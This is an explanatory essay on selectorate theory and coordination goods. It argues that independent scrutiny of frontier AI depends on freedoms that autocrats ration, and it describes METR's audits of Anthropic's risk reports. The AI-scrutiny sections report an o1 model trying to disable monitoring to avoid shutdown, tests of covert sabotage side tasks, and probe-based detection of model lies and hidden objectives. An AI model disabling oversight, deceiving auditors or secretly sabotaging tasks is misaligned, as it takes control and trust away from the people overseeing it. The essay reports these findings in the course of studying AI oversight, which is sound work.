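# Independent scrutiny of frontier AI as a coordination good

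## What are coordination goods, and why do autocrats ration them?

A coordination good is a public good that strongly affects whether political opponents can organise but has little effect on economic growth. The standard example is a free press; another is the right to demonstrate peacefully. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) proposed the term in *Development and Democracy* to explain how countries such as China could grow rich without becoming democratic. They argued that autocrats had learned to ration these few goods while supplying the public goods an economy needs. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because outside checks on AI developers seem to require some of the same freedoms that a political opposition needs.

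### Selectorate theory

The 2005 argument grew out of selectorate theory, a more general account of how leaders keep power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues present the theory in its plainest form in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office and spend public money accordingly.

Whether a leader stays in power depends on two groups, the selectorate and the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for the next king was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate was close to the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. The rulers could therefore easily replace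 any disloyal supporter. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and a clan of close kinsmen. An autocracy, in these terms, is a regime whose leader depends on a small winning coalition and does not face removal in free elections.

Leaders win support by providing private and public goods. Private goods, such as rigged contracts, jobs for relatives, permission to take bribes and protection from the courts, go only to members of the leader's coalition. Public goods, such as national defence or public health, reach everybody, including the leader's opponents. Which kind wins more loyalty depends on how many people the leader has to satisfy.

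Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend, and spending it all on public goods such as clean water would be worth $500 to each resident. If the winning coalition has 100 members, the ruler can instead give each of them $1 million. No supporter would trade that for $500 worth of clean water, and a ruler who provided the water anyway would soon face a rival offering the million. If the coalition has 1,000,000 members, the same money comes to $100 each, so an equally selfish ruler would buy more support by providing clean water. In this made-up example, public goods become the better choice once the coalition exceeds 200,000 members.

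Real leaders buy a mixture of public goods and private rewards, which *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models as a budget. A leader spends pg + Wz, where g is the amount of public goods, p their price, z the private reward to each supporter and W the size of the winning coalition. Coalition size therefore acts as the price of private rewards. Each extra supporter makes a given z more expensive, while g costs the same however many people enjoy it.

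A small coalition also makes supporters more loyal. A challenger can promise the incumbent's backers a great deal, but a challenger who wins will probably reshuffle the coalition, so those backers can't count on a place in the new one. In the model, each member of a selectorate of size S has a W/S chance of a lasting place in a coalition of size W. That chance is 1 in 10,000 with a coalition of 100 and a selectorate of a million, and about 1 in 2 in a two-candidate election by majority vote. Someone who defects from a small coalition gives up a large private income for a small chance of a lasting place in the next one, so most members stay loyal even when the leader governs badly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that the few autocrats who concentrate on public goods tend to shorten their time in office.

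### Which public goods help an opposition

Autocrats are stingy with some public goods but not others, whereas the theory so far predicts that they will be stingy with all of them. Fidel Castro greatly improved public health care in Cuba, and Kim Jong Il's government set out to raise North Korean literacy above 95 percent, but neither man tolerated an independent press. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs explain the difference by how much each good would help an opposition.

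They challenge an old expectation, popularised by the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, that economic growth creates an educated middle class, which then demands political power. They agree that growth pushes in this direction, because it makes office more valuable to hold, gives more people the time and money for politics, and brings people into cities, where new groups can reach them easily. But before discontented people can take power, they still have to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and settle on a plan, which political scientists call strategic coordination. A government that makes those activities difficult enough can enjoy the growth and delay its political consequences, sometimes for decades.

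Bueno de Mesquita and Downs name four kinds of good on which strategic coordination depends:

- Political rights, meaning free speech and the rights to organise and to demonstrate peacefully.
- Wider human rights, including freedom from arbitrary arrest, physical abuse and discrimination, and the right to travel at home and abroad.
- Press freedom, which lets groups with different grievances discover a common interest.
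- Accessible higher education, which teaches people to communicate and organise and enlarges the pool of possible rival leaders.

Higher education fits the definition least well because a modern economy also needs graduates. Governments do not restrict these goods to save money. Most cost no more than other public goods, and some cost more to suppress than to allow, as when a government pays to jam foreign broadcasts and produce its own propaganda.

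Coordination goods differ from core public goods such as roads, primary education and basic health care, which a ruler can supply without much helping opponents to organise. Withholding these goods angers the public and damages the economy. The term "core public goods" can mislead readers of the technical literature, because a 2008 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith uses it for free speech, free assembly and a free press, which are coordination goods. Roads may also not count as a public good when a president builds them for a loyal district rather than for everyone. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, a district-level study by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, classes road construction with maize vouchers as a private reward.

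Rationing in China, Russia and Venezuela prompted the 2005 essay. China periodically blocked Google's English-language news service and made Microsoft bar words such as "freedom" and "democracy" from its blogging software. Vladimir Putin put Russia's national television networks under strict government control. Venezuela passed a law in December 2004 that let Hugo Chávez ban news reports of violent protests. Ordinary commerce carried on in all three countries. Earlier dictatorships had often suppressed both sorts of good at once and wrecked their economies, and the essay described Myanmar and Zimbabwe as still doing so.

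### The 2005 study and its survival figure

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested the idea on about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. They found that allowing a free press and ensuring civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent. Other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it. Autocrats also suppressed coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. The more they suppressed coordination goods, the longer democracy lagged behind economic growth. Suppression did not stop economies from growing, except at the highest levels of income per head.

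It is unclear whether the estimated cut of "15 to 20 percent" in a government's chance of lasting another year is relative or in percentage points. The difference is small for a secure government: a 90 percent chance would fall to 72 to 76.5 percent if the cut is relative, and to 70 to 75 percent if it is in percentage points. The difference is larger for a shaky government, whose 50 percent chance would fall to 40 to 42.5 percent or to 30 to 35 percent.

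On either reading, the effect is very large if it persists. For the government that began with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, the chance of lasting five years would fall from 59 percent to between 17 and 26 percent. Readers would need to see the statistical model to assess an effect of that size. The essay, written for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, has no tables and doesn't list the other factors controlled for, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

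The finding is also correlational. Press freedom was not assigned at random, and a government that is already losing its grip may lose control of the newspapers first, or may loosen that control in the hope of buying time. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022), a later paper from the same school, estimates each leader's risk of facing a revolution or a coup from the leader's health and experience, the state of the economy and existing institutions, and uses those risks to predict political change. Leaders who had more to fear from the masses liberalised, while leaders who had more to fear from insiders tightened their rule. If frightened leaders are the ones who open up, some of the governments that fell after freeing the press were already in trouble, and the 15 to 20 percent figure overstates the effect of press freedom itself. There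 is also a bias in the other direction, since an autocrat who feels very secure can tolerate a freer press.

### Clarke and Stone's criticism

The evidence for the underlying theory has held up less well. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the theory's main statement, claimed that the size of the winning coalition explains most of what people credit to democracy in general. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found a mistake in the book's statistics.

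Coalition size and democracy are hard to separate because their correlation is about 0.8. An ordinary regression that includes both attributes the variation they share to neither. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) instead predicted democracy from the size of the coalition and the selectorate, then used only the part of democracy that this prediction missed as its control. That leftover is by construction unrelated to coalition size, so the regression attributed all the shared variation to coalition size. Clarke and Stone prove that this biases the estimate exactly as much as leaving democracy out of the analysis.

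In the original analysis of government spending, the coefficient on coalition size was +2.32, meaning larger coalitions went with higher spending, as the theory predicts. With democracy and national income entered properly, it became −4.47. Of the 70 coefficients that Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 were significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy is, in Clarke and Stone's judgment, more than four times too high. They also count the results closest to coordination goods, those on civil liberties and political rights, among the ones that fail.

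Clarke and Stone acknowledge that the theory might be right and the data at fault. The 2003 measure of coalition size takes only five values, and the measure of the selectorate takes three. A quarter of the coalition measure's points also come from having a competitive party system, which is close to being a political right, so using the measure to test whether large coalitions produce political rights is partly circular.

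*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) conceded the statistical point and ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy without the faulty method. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did in 25 of the 31. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) later replaced the crude measure with one built from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. In tests on 30 measures of government policy, the new measure generally outperformed eight standard indicators of regime type. This is a respectable recovery, though the retest and the new measure both come from people with a stake in the theory.

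The claim about coordination goods can be true even if Clarke and Stone are right about coalition size. An autocrat has reason to restrict a free press if it makes removal more likely, whether political scientists attribute press freedom to large coalitions or to democracy more broadly. Testing whether it does requires evidence on protest and revolt.

### Public goods that help revolt

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added the danger of revolt to the theory in their 2008 paper. In their model, public goods make people more content and so less inclined to rebel, but some also make it easier to organise, which raises the chance that a rebellion succeeds.

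In the paper's numerical example, a leader whose winning coalition has fewer than 39 members supplies so few public goods that people want change but cannot organise to get it. Above 662 members, people could organise but live well enough not to bother. Between those sizes, the leader supplies enough public goods for people to revolt but too few to stop them wanting to, and so has to either cut or raise them. The leader does better by cutting them until revolt is hopeless if the coalition has up to 494 members, and by raising them until people lose interest in revolt if it is larger.

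Money from oil or foreign aid makes rulers more likely to cut coordination goods. A ruler who depends on taxes needs productive citizens, who need to communicate and move about, but oil income lets a ruler do without much of that. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where mass unrest was growing and the coalition was as small as possible, extra oil or aid income worth 10 percent of national output was associated with a fall in coordination goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. In countries with large coalitions, it had no significant effect. Their data are rough, and general strikes count both as a sign of free assembly and as a sign of revolutionary threat. The results were similar when they used a standard civil liberties score instead of their own index.

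*Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, provides more direct evidence on the press. In small-coalition states, a one-step improvement on a three-step scale of press freedom raised the level of protests, riots, strikes and revolts slightly more than a serious earthquake did. Growing unrest in turn raised a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by roughly 20 to 30 percent for each standard deviation, although the effect was not significant in every version of the test. Neither link appeared in large-coalition states. These results support the mechanism better than a correlation between press freedom and survival in office could. However, the counts of unrest come from media reports, so part of the measured increase may be a freer press reporting more of the unrest that was happening anyway.

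The same work qualifies the 2005 definition, in which Bueno de Mesquita and Downs described coordination goods as having relatively little impact on growth. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith hold that suppressing these goods does reduce economic activity, and that this loss makes rulers who depend on taxes slower to suppress them. The two positions differ in degree, but the later one better explains why autocrats ration coordination goods and rarely abolish them. An autocrat gives up some output for some safety, and the terms of that trade depend on the source of the ruler's revenue. They may also depend on how finely censors can separate useful complaint from organised opposition.

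Leaders also provide fewer public goods and fewer freedoms the longer they rule, according to *Political Life Cycles* by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita. Over the years a leader removes unreliable supporters, and those who remain expect to keep their places and become willing to put down protest for the leader. The effect is small compared with the differences between types of regime, and it also appears in democracies.

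### Frontier AI and independent scrutiny

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Scrutiny of an AI developer is independent when the people examining it are not under its control. It takes four forms: outside audits, which check a developer's safety claims against non-public information; whistleblowing by people who work there; published evaluations of what the models can do and how they behave; and open criticism by experts.

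## Why would AI safety depend on the freedoms that political opposition needs?

Audits, whistleblowing, published evaluations and expert criticism all require people outside a developer's control to obtain information and pass it on. Political opposition requires much the same. The overlap is the basis for an argument that autocracies are badly placed to keep frontier AI safe:

1. Serious AI hazards are often visible first to insiders and specialists.
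2. Developers and officials have reasons to hide those hazards or discount them.
3. Independent scrutiny corrects this by bringing hidden hazards to light.
4. Each form of scrutiny needs particular freedoms, such as the freedom to publish or to found an association.
5. Those freedoms also help a government's opponents, so autocrats restrict them.
6. Autocracies therefore undersupply scrutiny and carry more undetected risk.

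No published work seems to set out the whole argument in this form. Writers on AI policy have argued for the first four claims, mostly with American companies in mind. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argued for the fifth without discussing AI. Drexel and Kelley, two researchers at the American think tank Center for a New American Security, make a claim close to the sixth in their *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They discuss censorship and cover-ups at length, but not audits or published evaluations.

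Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State, said on Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of emerging technologies* that she would rather see mistakes with new technology happen in a democracy, which has congressional hearings and investigative reporting, than in China, where "They'll hide it." Rice took this as a reason for America to move fast and regulate lightly. But hearings and newspaper investigations mostly come after a mistake, so they help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures happen first and people learn from them.

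*Democratic resilience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to global catastrophes in general. New Zealand's government used to classify its national risk assessment, which drew harsh criticism once it became public. The post identifies no comparable documents from non-democratic states, but acknowledges that secret ones may exist.

### Who sees the hazards, and why they keep quiet

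In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

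*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, says that the leading developers know most about their models' capabilities and risks. California's legislature took up this point in *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers. Its findings call for wider access to information about frontier AI because companies research its effects internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can also cause harm without ever being released, for example through its use inside the company.

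Other hazards show up only under specialised tests. OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, described tests in which the model was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of these tests. An ordinary user would be unlikely to discover this behaviour.

Companies and governments have different reasons for keeping quiet. The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* cites AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. William Saunders, who signed it after leaving OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions by themselves. He called for an independent oversight body and for the public and scientists to have a say.

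Even officials who care about the victims of a disaster may hide it if reporting it would hurt their careers and hiding it would not. In the 1990s, at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. According to Drexel and Kelley, local officials suppressed early reports for years, and many of them were promoted even after the effects became known.

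The history of older industries is better evidence that companies conceal hazards than that insiders see them first. In Bommasani and colleagues' account, tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. But outside scientists had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative, but academic scientists were reaching similar results. Outsiders could study smokers and the atmosphere without a company's permission. They can study an AI model in a similar way only once it is public, and even then most developers don't disclose the details of training and internal use.

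Scrutiny corrects concealment only if someone outside the company finds the hazard, the finding reaches people who can act on it, and they act. Bommasani and colleagues write that outside evaluators number in the thousands, have more varied backgrounds than a company's own staff, and have no commercial ties to the developer. These advantages mainly help them find hazards. In the same report, Bommasani and colleagues warn that transparency does not guarantee accountability, so the claim that scrutiny makes AI safer needs evidence about what companies and governments do once hazards are found.

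### Which freedoms each form of scrutiny needs

Five freedoms matter most: founding and funding an association, speaking without reprisal, publishing, obtaining documents and suing.

An outside auditor needs an organisation and an income that the developer does not control. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence and to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Funding is already a problem in democracies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into. Evaluators would then not depend on a single company, although the industry would still be paying them.

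Reprisals can come from an employer as well as from the state. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Congress members Warren and Trahan cited revelations that the company's contracts with employees had routinely barred them from ever criticising it. Whistleblower laws often don't help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

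Publishing a finding lets others check it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

Courts can force companies to disclose what they know, as lawsuits eventually did with American tobacco companies, though only after decades of deaths. But companies can also take researchers to court, so researchers need protection from being sued. Many AI companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a "safe harbor", a promise that companies would not ban or sue people who test models in good faith.

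The table gives a rough judgement of how much each form of scrutiny depends on each freedom.

| Form of scrutiny | Founding and funding an association | Speaking without reprisal | Publishing | Obtaining documents | Suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Essential: the auditor needs its own organisation and income | Essential: staff must be able to report bad results | Helpful: a confidential report can still reach a board or regulator | Essential: audits rest on non-public information | Helpful: courts can enforce access |
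| Whistleblowing | Helpful: unions and charities can provide lawyers and money | Essential | Helpful: the press is a last resort when official channels fail | Helpful: insiders often have the documents but need permission to share them | Essential: a court can compensate someone who loses a job |
| Published evaluations | Essential for outside evaluators, though developers can publish their own | Essential when results embarrass a developer | Essential | Helpful: many tests need only access to the model | Helpful: courts can protect testers from legal threats |
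| Expert criticism | Helpful: universities and learned societies give critics a base | Essential | Essential | Helpful: critics can work from public evidence, with less certainty | Helpful: courts can dismiss suits meant to silence critics |

Every form of independent scrutiny requires that people can speak without reprisal, at least to someone with authority. The forms differ more in how much they depend on the public. Open criticism by experts needs a free press, but a confidential audit can work without one.

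### Why autocrats would restrict these freedoms

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's list of coordination goods includes the freedom to speak, publish and organise, as well as protection from arbitrary arrest, which a whistleblower needs as much as a dissident does. The list does not include access to company documents or the right to sue a company, which probably help an opposition less.

Autocrats often restrict organisations with no political programme, so they might restrict an AI safety group even though it would have no plan to overthrow anyone. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs give the example of Vietnam in *Richer but Not Freer*, the Hoover Institution's version of their 2005 essay. Vietnam placed strict controls on religious organisations and branded the leaders of unauthorised ones, including Catholics, Mennonites and some Buddhists, as subversives.

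Organisations founded for one purpose can also take up another. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* recounts the political scientist Eva Bellin's argument that differences in civil society partly explain why Tunisia became a democracy after the Arab Spring and Egypt did not. Tunisia had a large, independent trade union federation that pushed the new government towards democracy, whereas Egypt's rulers had repressed or co-opted such groups. A ruler who learned from these cases would distrust any independent organisation with members, money and a public voice, whatever its stated purpose.

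### Drexel and Kelley on China

Drexel and Kelley open with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes caused an accident that the Soviet authorities then made worse. They expect AI accidents to follow a similar course in China, for two main reasons.

One danger of censorship is that the public doesn't learn from earlier disasters. Chinese censors limit news of accidents, which produces what Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia". People who don't hear about disasters can't demand safer practice, and they become too optimistic about new technology. In surveys, nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

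The other is that officials learn of trouble too late, because their subordinates hide it. After the government concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, it spent $850 million on public health systems designed to prevent another cover-up. COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, but the government did not acknowledge until January 20 that people could catch the virus from each other. By then, seven million people had left the city. Officials still had reasons to withhold bad news, even though the new systems gave them a way to report it.

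Soon after the article appeared, Kelley told Joe Webster in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers have "essentially no protections in the PRC" and that few people there were warning of AI's dangers. China has since set up a national AI safety network, CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying. The network gives influential experts a platform, but because they are close to the government, it is unclear how freely they could criticise it.

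The article gives stronger evidence that censorship makes disasters worse than that it makes AI accidents more likely. Drexel and Kelley chose cases of failure under authoritarian rule and did not compare them with similar failures elsewhere. They also mention a simpler explanation for China's optimism, that new technology arrived there as people were escaping poverty. They accept that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new AI capabilities. A country with little scrutiny and weaker models could be safer than one with more scrutiny and stronger models, so the comparison between authoritarian states and democracies holds only when their AI is equally advanced.

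*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. It predicts that a Chinese lead in AI would mean less effort to prevent AI systems from seizing control, partly because the West's longer experience of AI research has given it more people who understand the danger. If that is the main cause, the gap should shrink as Chinese researchers gain experience, even if censorship stays the same.

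### A simple model of the ruler's choice

Autocrats would have a selfish reason to allow scrutiny if an AI disaster could end their rule. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI agents could make authoritarian states less secure, because punishment and loyalty to the regime cannot motivate them the way they motivate human officials. A simple illustrative model shows when that danger would outweigh the political risk of allowing scrutiny.

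Suppose that a ruler cares only about staying in power. This is an exaggeration, though *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports a related observation by the risk analyst Chauncey Starr, that autocratic governments set safety thresholds to preserve the regime. Let s be the ruler's chance of surviving the year's ordinary political threats, and p the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that would end the rule. Allowing scrutiny cuts political survival by a share c and removes a share r of the catastrophic risk. If the two dangers are independent, the ruler's chance of lasting the year is:

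- without scrutiny: s(1 − p)
- with scrutiny: s(1 − c)(1 − (1 − r)p)

The ruler allows scrutiny if the second number is larger. Since s appears in both, it cancels, leaving:

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − r)p) > 1 − p

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > c / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))

Suppose c is 0.15, the lower end of Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's estimate of how much a free press and civil liberties reduce an autocrat's chance of survival, treated as a proportional reduction. If scrutiny removes half of the risk (r = 0.5), the threshold is 0.15/0.575, or about 26 percent a year. Leaving ordinary politics aside, at a yearly risk of 20 percent the ruler has an 80 percent chance of surviving without scrutiny and a 76.5 percent chance with it, so the ruler refuses. At 30 percent, the chances are 70 percent without scrutiny and about 72 percent with it, so the ruler agrees.

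Suppose the ruler can allow scrutiny of AI without freeing the press in general, and that doing so causes the ruler a tenth of the political damage (c = 0.015). The threshold then falls to about 3 percent.

| Share of risk that scrutiny removes (r) | Threshold if c = 0.15 | Threshold if c = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 1.7% |

Making scrutiny more effective helps less than reducing the political risk it poses to the ruler. Even if scrutiny removed all the risk from AI, the threshold for allowing scrutiny would only fall to c, because the ruler could still lose power to political opponents.

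*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two self-interested states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It uses an expert-based figure of 15 percent for the risk of catastrophe, which appears to cover the whole transition to superintelligence. Spread evenly, that is about 1.6 percent a year over ten years, or 3.2 percent a year over five. Both rates are far below 26 percent, so on these numbers a ruler who must free the press to get scrutiny would refuse it. They are fairly close to 3 percent, so a ruler who can allow scrutiny without freeing the press might accept it.

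The model leaves out a good deal:

- Rulers may fear death more than losing office. If a ruler counts a catastrophe as ten times as bad as being overthrown, and other threats are ignored, the threshold for c = 0.15 falls from 26 percent to about 3 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* likewise lets catastrophe count for more than losing the race.
- Many disasters would kill people without ending the rule, particularly if the victims lived abroad. The model's ruler ignores them.
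- Scrutiny may slow AI development, which a ruler may want for economic or military reasons. That adds to its cost.
- Part of the danger comes from AI built in other countries, which scrutiny at home does little to reduce.
- The political cost arrives at once, whereas the risk of catastrophe may grow over time. A ruler may put off scrutiny until it is too late to help.
- AI may itself change c. Writing in the Oman Observer, the political scientist Ian Bremmer suggests that AI surveillance could make closed political systems more stable than open ones. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* counters that such systems will still flag innocent people, who then resent the government, and miss some real opponents.

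The ruler also has to estimate p, but has silenced the people best placed to help. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprints the abstract of a paper on a related problem in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The paper uses Chinese censorship data to show that AI censors become less accurate where there has been more repression, because people who fear punishment reveal less. Farrell, Newman and Wallace also argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can distort dictators' decisions. A ruler who hears only good news about AI may put p at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, and so refuse scrutiny that even a purely selfish ruler would want if he knew the true figure.

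### Separability

Separability is the degree to which a ruler can allow technical scrutiny without also making political opposition easier. High separability means a low c. The conclusion of the six-step argument follows only on the unstated assumption that separability is low. If it were high, an autocrat could restrict the press and still let engineers report dangers.

The freedoms that AI safety needs may be hard to separate from those that political opposition needs, partly because people cannot always tell what is permitted. In GZERO Media's *How democracies nurture the growth of artificial intelligence*, the technology writer Azeem Azhar argues that researchers explore less when they do not know which questions are forbidden and the penalties are high. Clear government rules might not solve this, because the hazards themselves may be political. A finding that a private company's model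 helps people make weapons embarrasses the company, but the same finding embarrasses the government if the police or the army uses the model.

However, technical scrutiny involves few people, and much of it is hard for the public to follow. A ruler could have a small group of vetted experts inspect AI companies and report in private. Of the four forms, audits are the easiest to separate from politics this way, and open criticism by experts is the hardest.

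However, vetting also makes scrutiny less effective. Inspectors who owe their jobs to the ruler lack the freedom from political influence that Brundage and colleagues require of auditors, and they have the same reasons as other officials to soften bad news. Suppose vetting cuts c from 0.15 to 0.015 but also cuts the share of risk that scrutiny removes from a half to a tenth. The threshold then falls to 13 percent, half its original level, so the ruler is more willing to allow scrutiny, but nine tenths of the original risk remains.

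## What do outside auditors of frontier AI do, and what do they need?

Brundage and colleagues say outside auditors should check a developer's safety claims and judge how well it follows its own safety policies, the law and good industry practice. Audits based on non-public information are still uncommon, and most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When developers do share internal information, they usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they have a large say over the timing, the scope and what the assessor can publish. Much of what outsiders know about how these assessments work comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews, between October 2025 and November 2026, of risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a risk report, a developer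 publishes its argument about how dangerous its models are.

### How an audit proceeds

The auditor and the developer first agree on a scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a whole company for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Real audits have been much narrower. In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

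METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the date of each step:

- On March 6, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with some of the evidence behind the report. The team could discuss it with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel.
- On March 25, METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements.
- On April 14, METR sent a draft of the review.
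- On April 27, METR sent two finished versions. One judged the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.
- Anthropic then checked the text for sensitive information, as a nondisclosure agreement entitled it to do, and METR published on May 8.

The process took nine weeks. Anthropic had already released the model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the review could improve the company's later reports and decisions but could not delay the model's release. METR ran no new tests for the review. It used its earlier measurements of how long a software task Claude models can complete, along with other public evidence.

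Questioning staff can raise or lower an auditor's confidence in a company's evidence. While reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR criticised the company's evidence on whether its training rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic replied that an automated scan for such rewards had failed on 4 percent of the training tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. METR downgraded its criticism from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its tests of whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task. The flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was mildly reassuring, but they also led METR to expect more undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made both exchanges public.

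Sharing a draft lets the company correct mistakes, but also lets it lobby for a more favorable verdict. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have formal opportunities to correct factual errors, and they want safeguards against pressure. The safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

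### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular AI system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The methods for AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers.

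METR's reviews in the first half of 2026 look closest to AAL-1. For instance, when Anthropic followed up with some of its staff about their survey answers, METR received only summaries of the conversations. An audit at this level can catch bad reasoning by an honest company, but a company determined to deceive its auditors probably could.

Audit findings also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. They would combine occasional deep assessments with automatic monitoring and with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

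### What access buys

Auditors usually ask for more access and companies usually resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much difference access makes. The study used small neural networks, called probes, as simulated auditors, and varied their access to the inside of the model, their data (the number of questions a probe could put to the model) and their computing power (the size of the probe). With the least access, a probe received only the model's answers. With more access, it also received the model's numerical confidence in those answers, and then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between question and answer).

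The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. If a model gives one group an average score of 0.6 and the other 0.5, the gap is 0.1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and found that more questions and bigger probes improved the estimates more than deeper access did. This makes sense because an auditor who collects enough answers can see the gap between the two averages.

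Another task was to catch a developer passing off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's question. Access to the model's layers was decisive here, and the layers nearest the input helped most, presumably because they hold the clearest traces of what the model was responding to.

The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Giving the probes access to one hidden layer made a large difference, but access to more layers added little. More data and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, deeper access did not always help, although larger probes still did.

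These results suggest that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access by asking more questions, but not when the audited company might be cheating. That exception matters for catastrophic risk because an auditor has to consider that the company or the model may be hiding something. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

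However, the experiments differ greatly from a real audit. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the probes learned from labeled examples, which real auditors often lack. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to documents, logs or staff, which METR's reviews have mostly relied on.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

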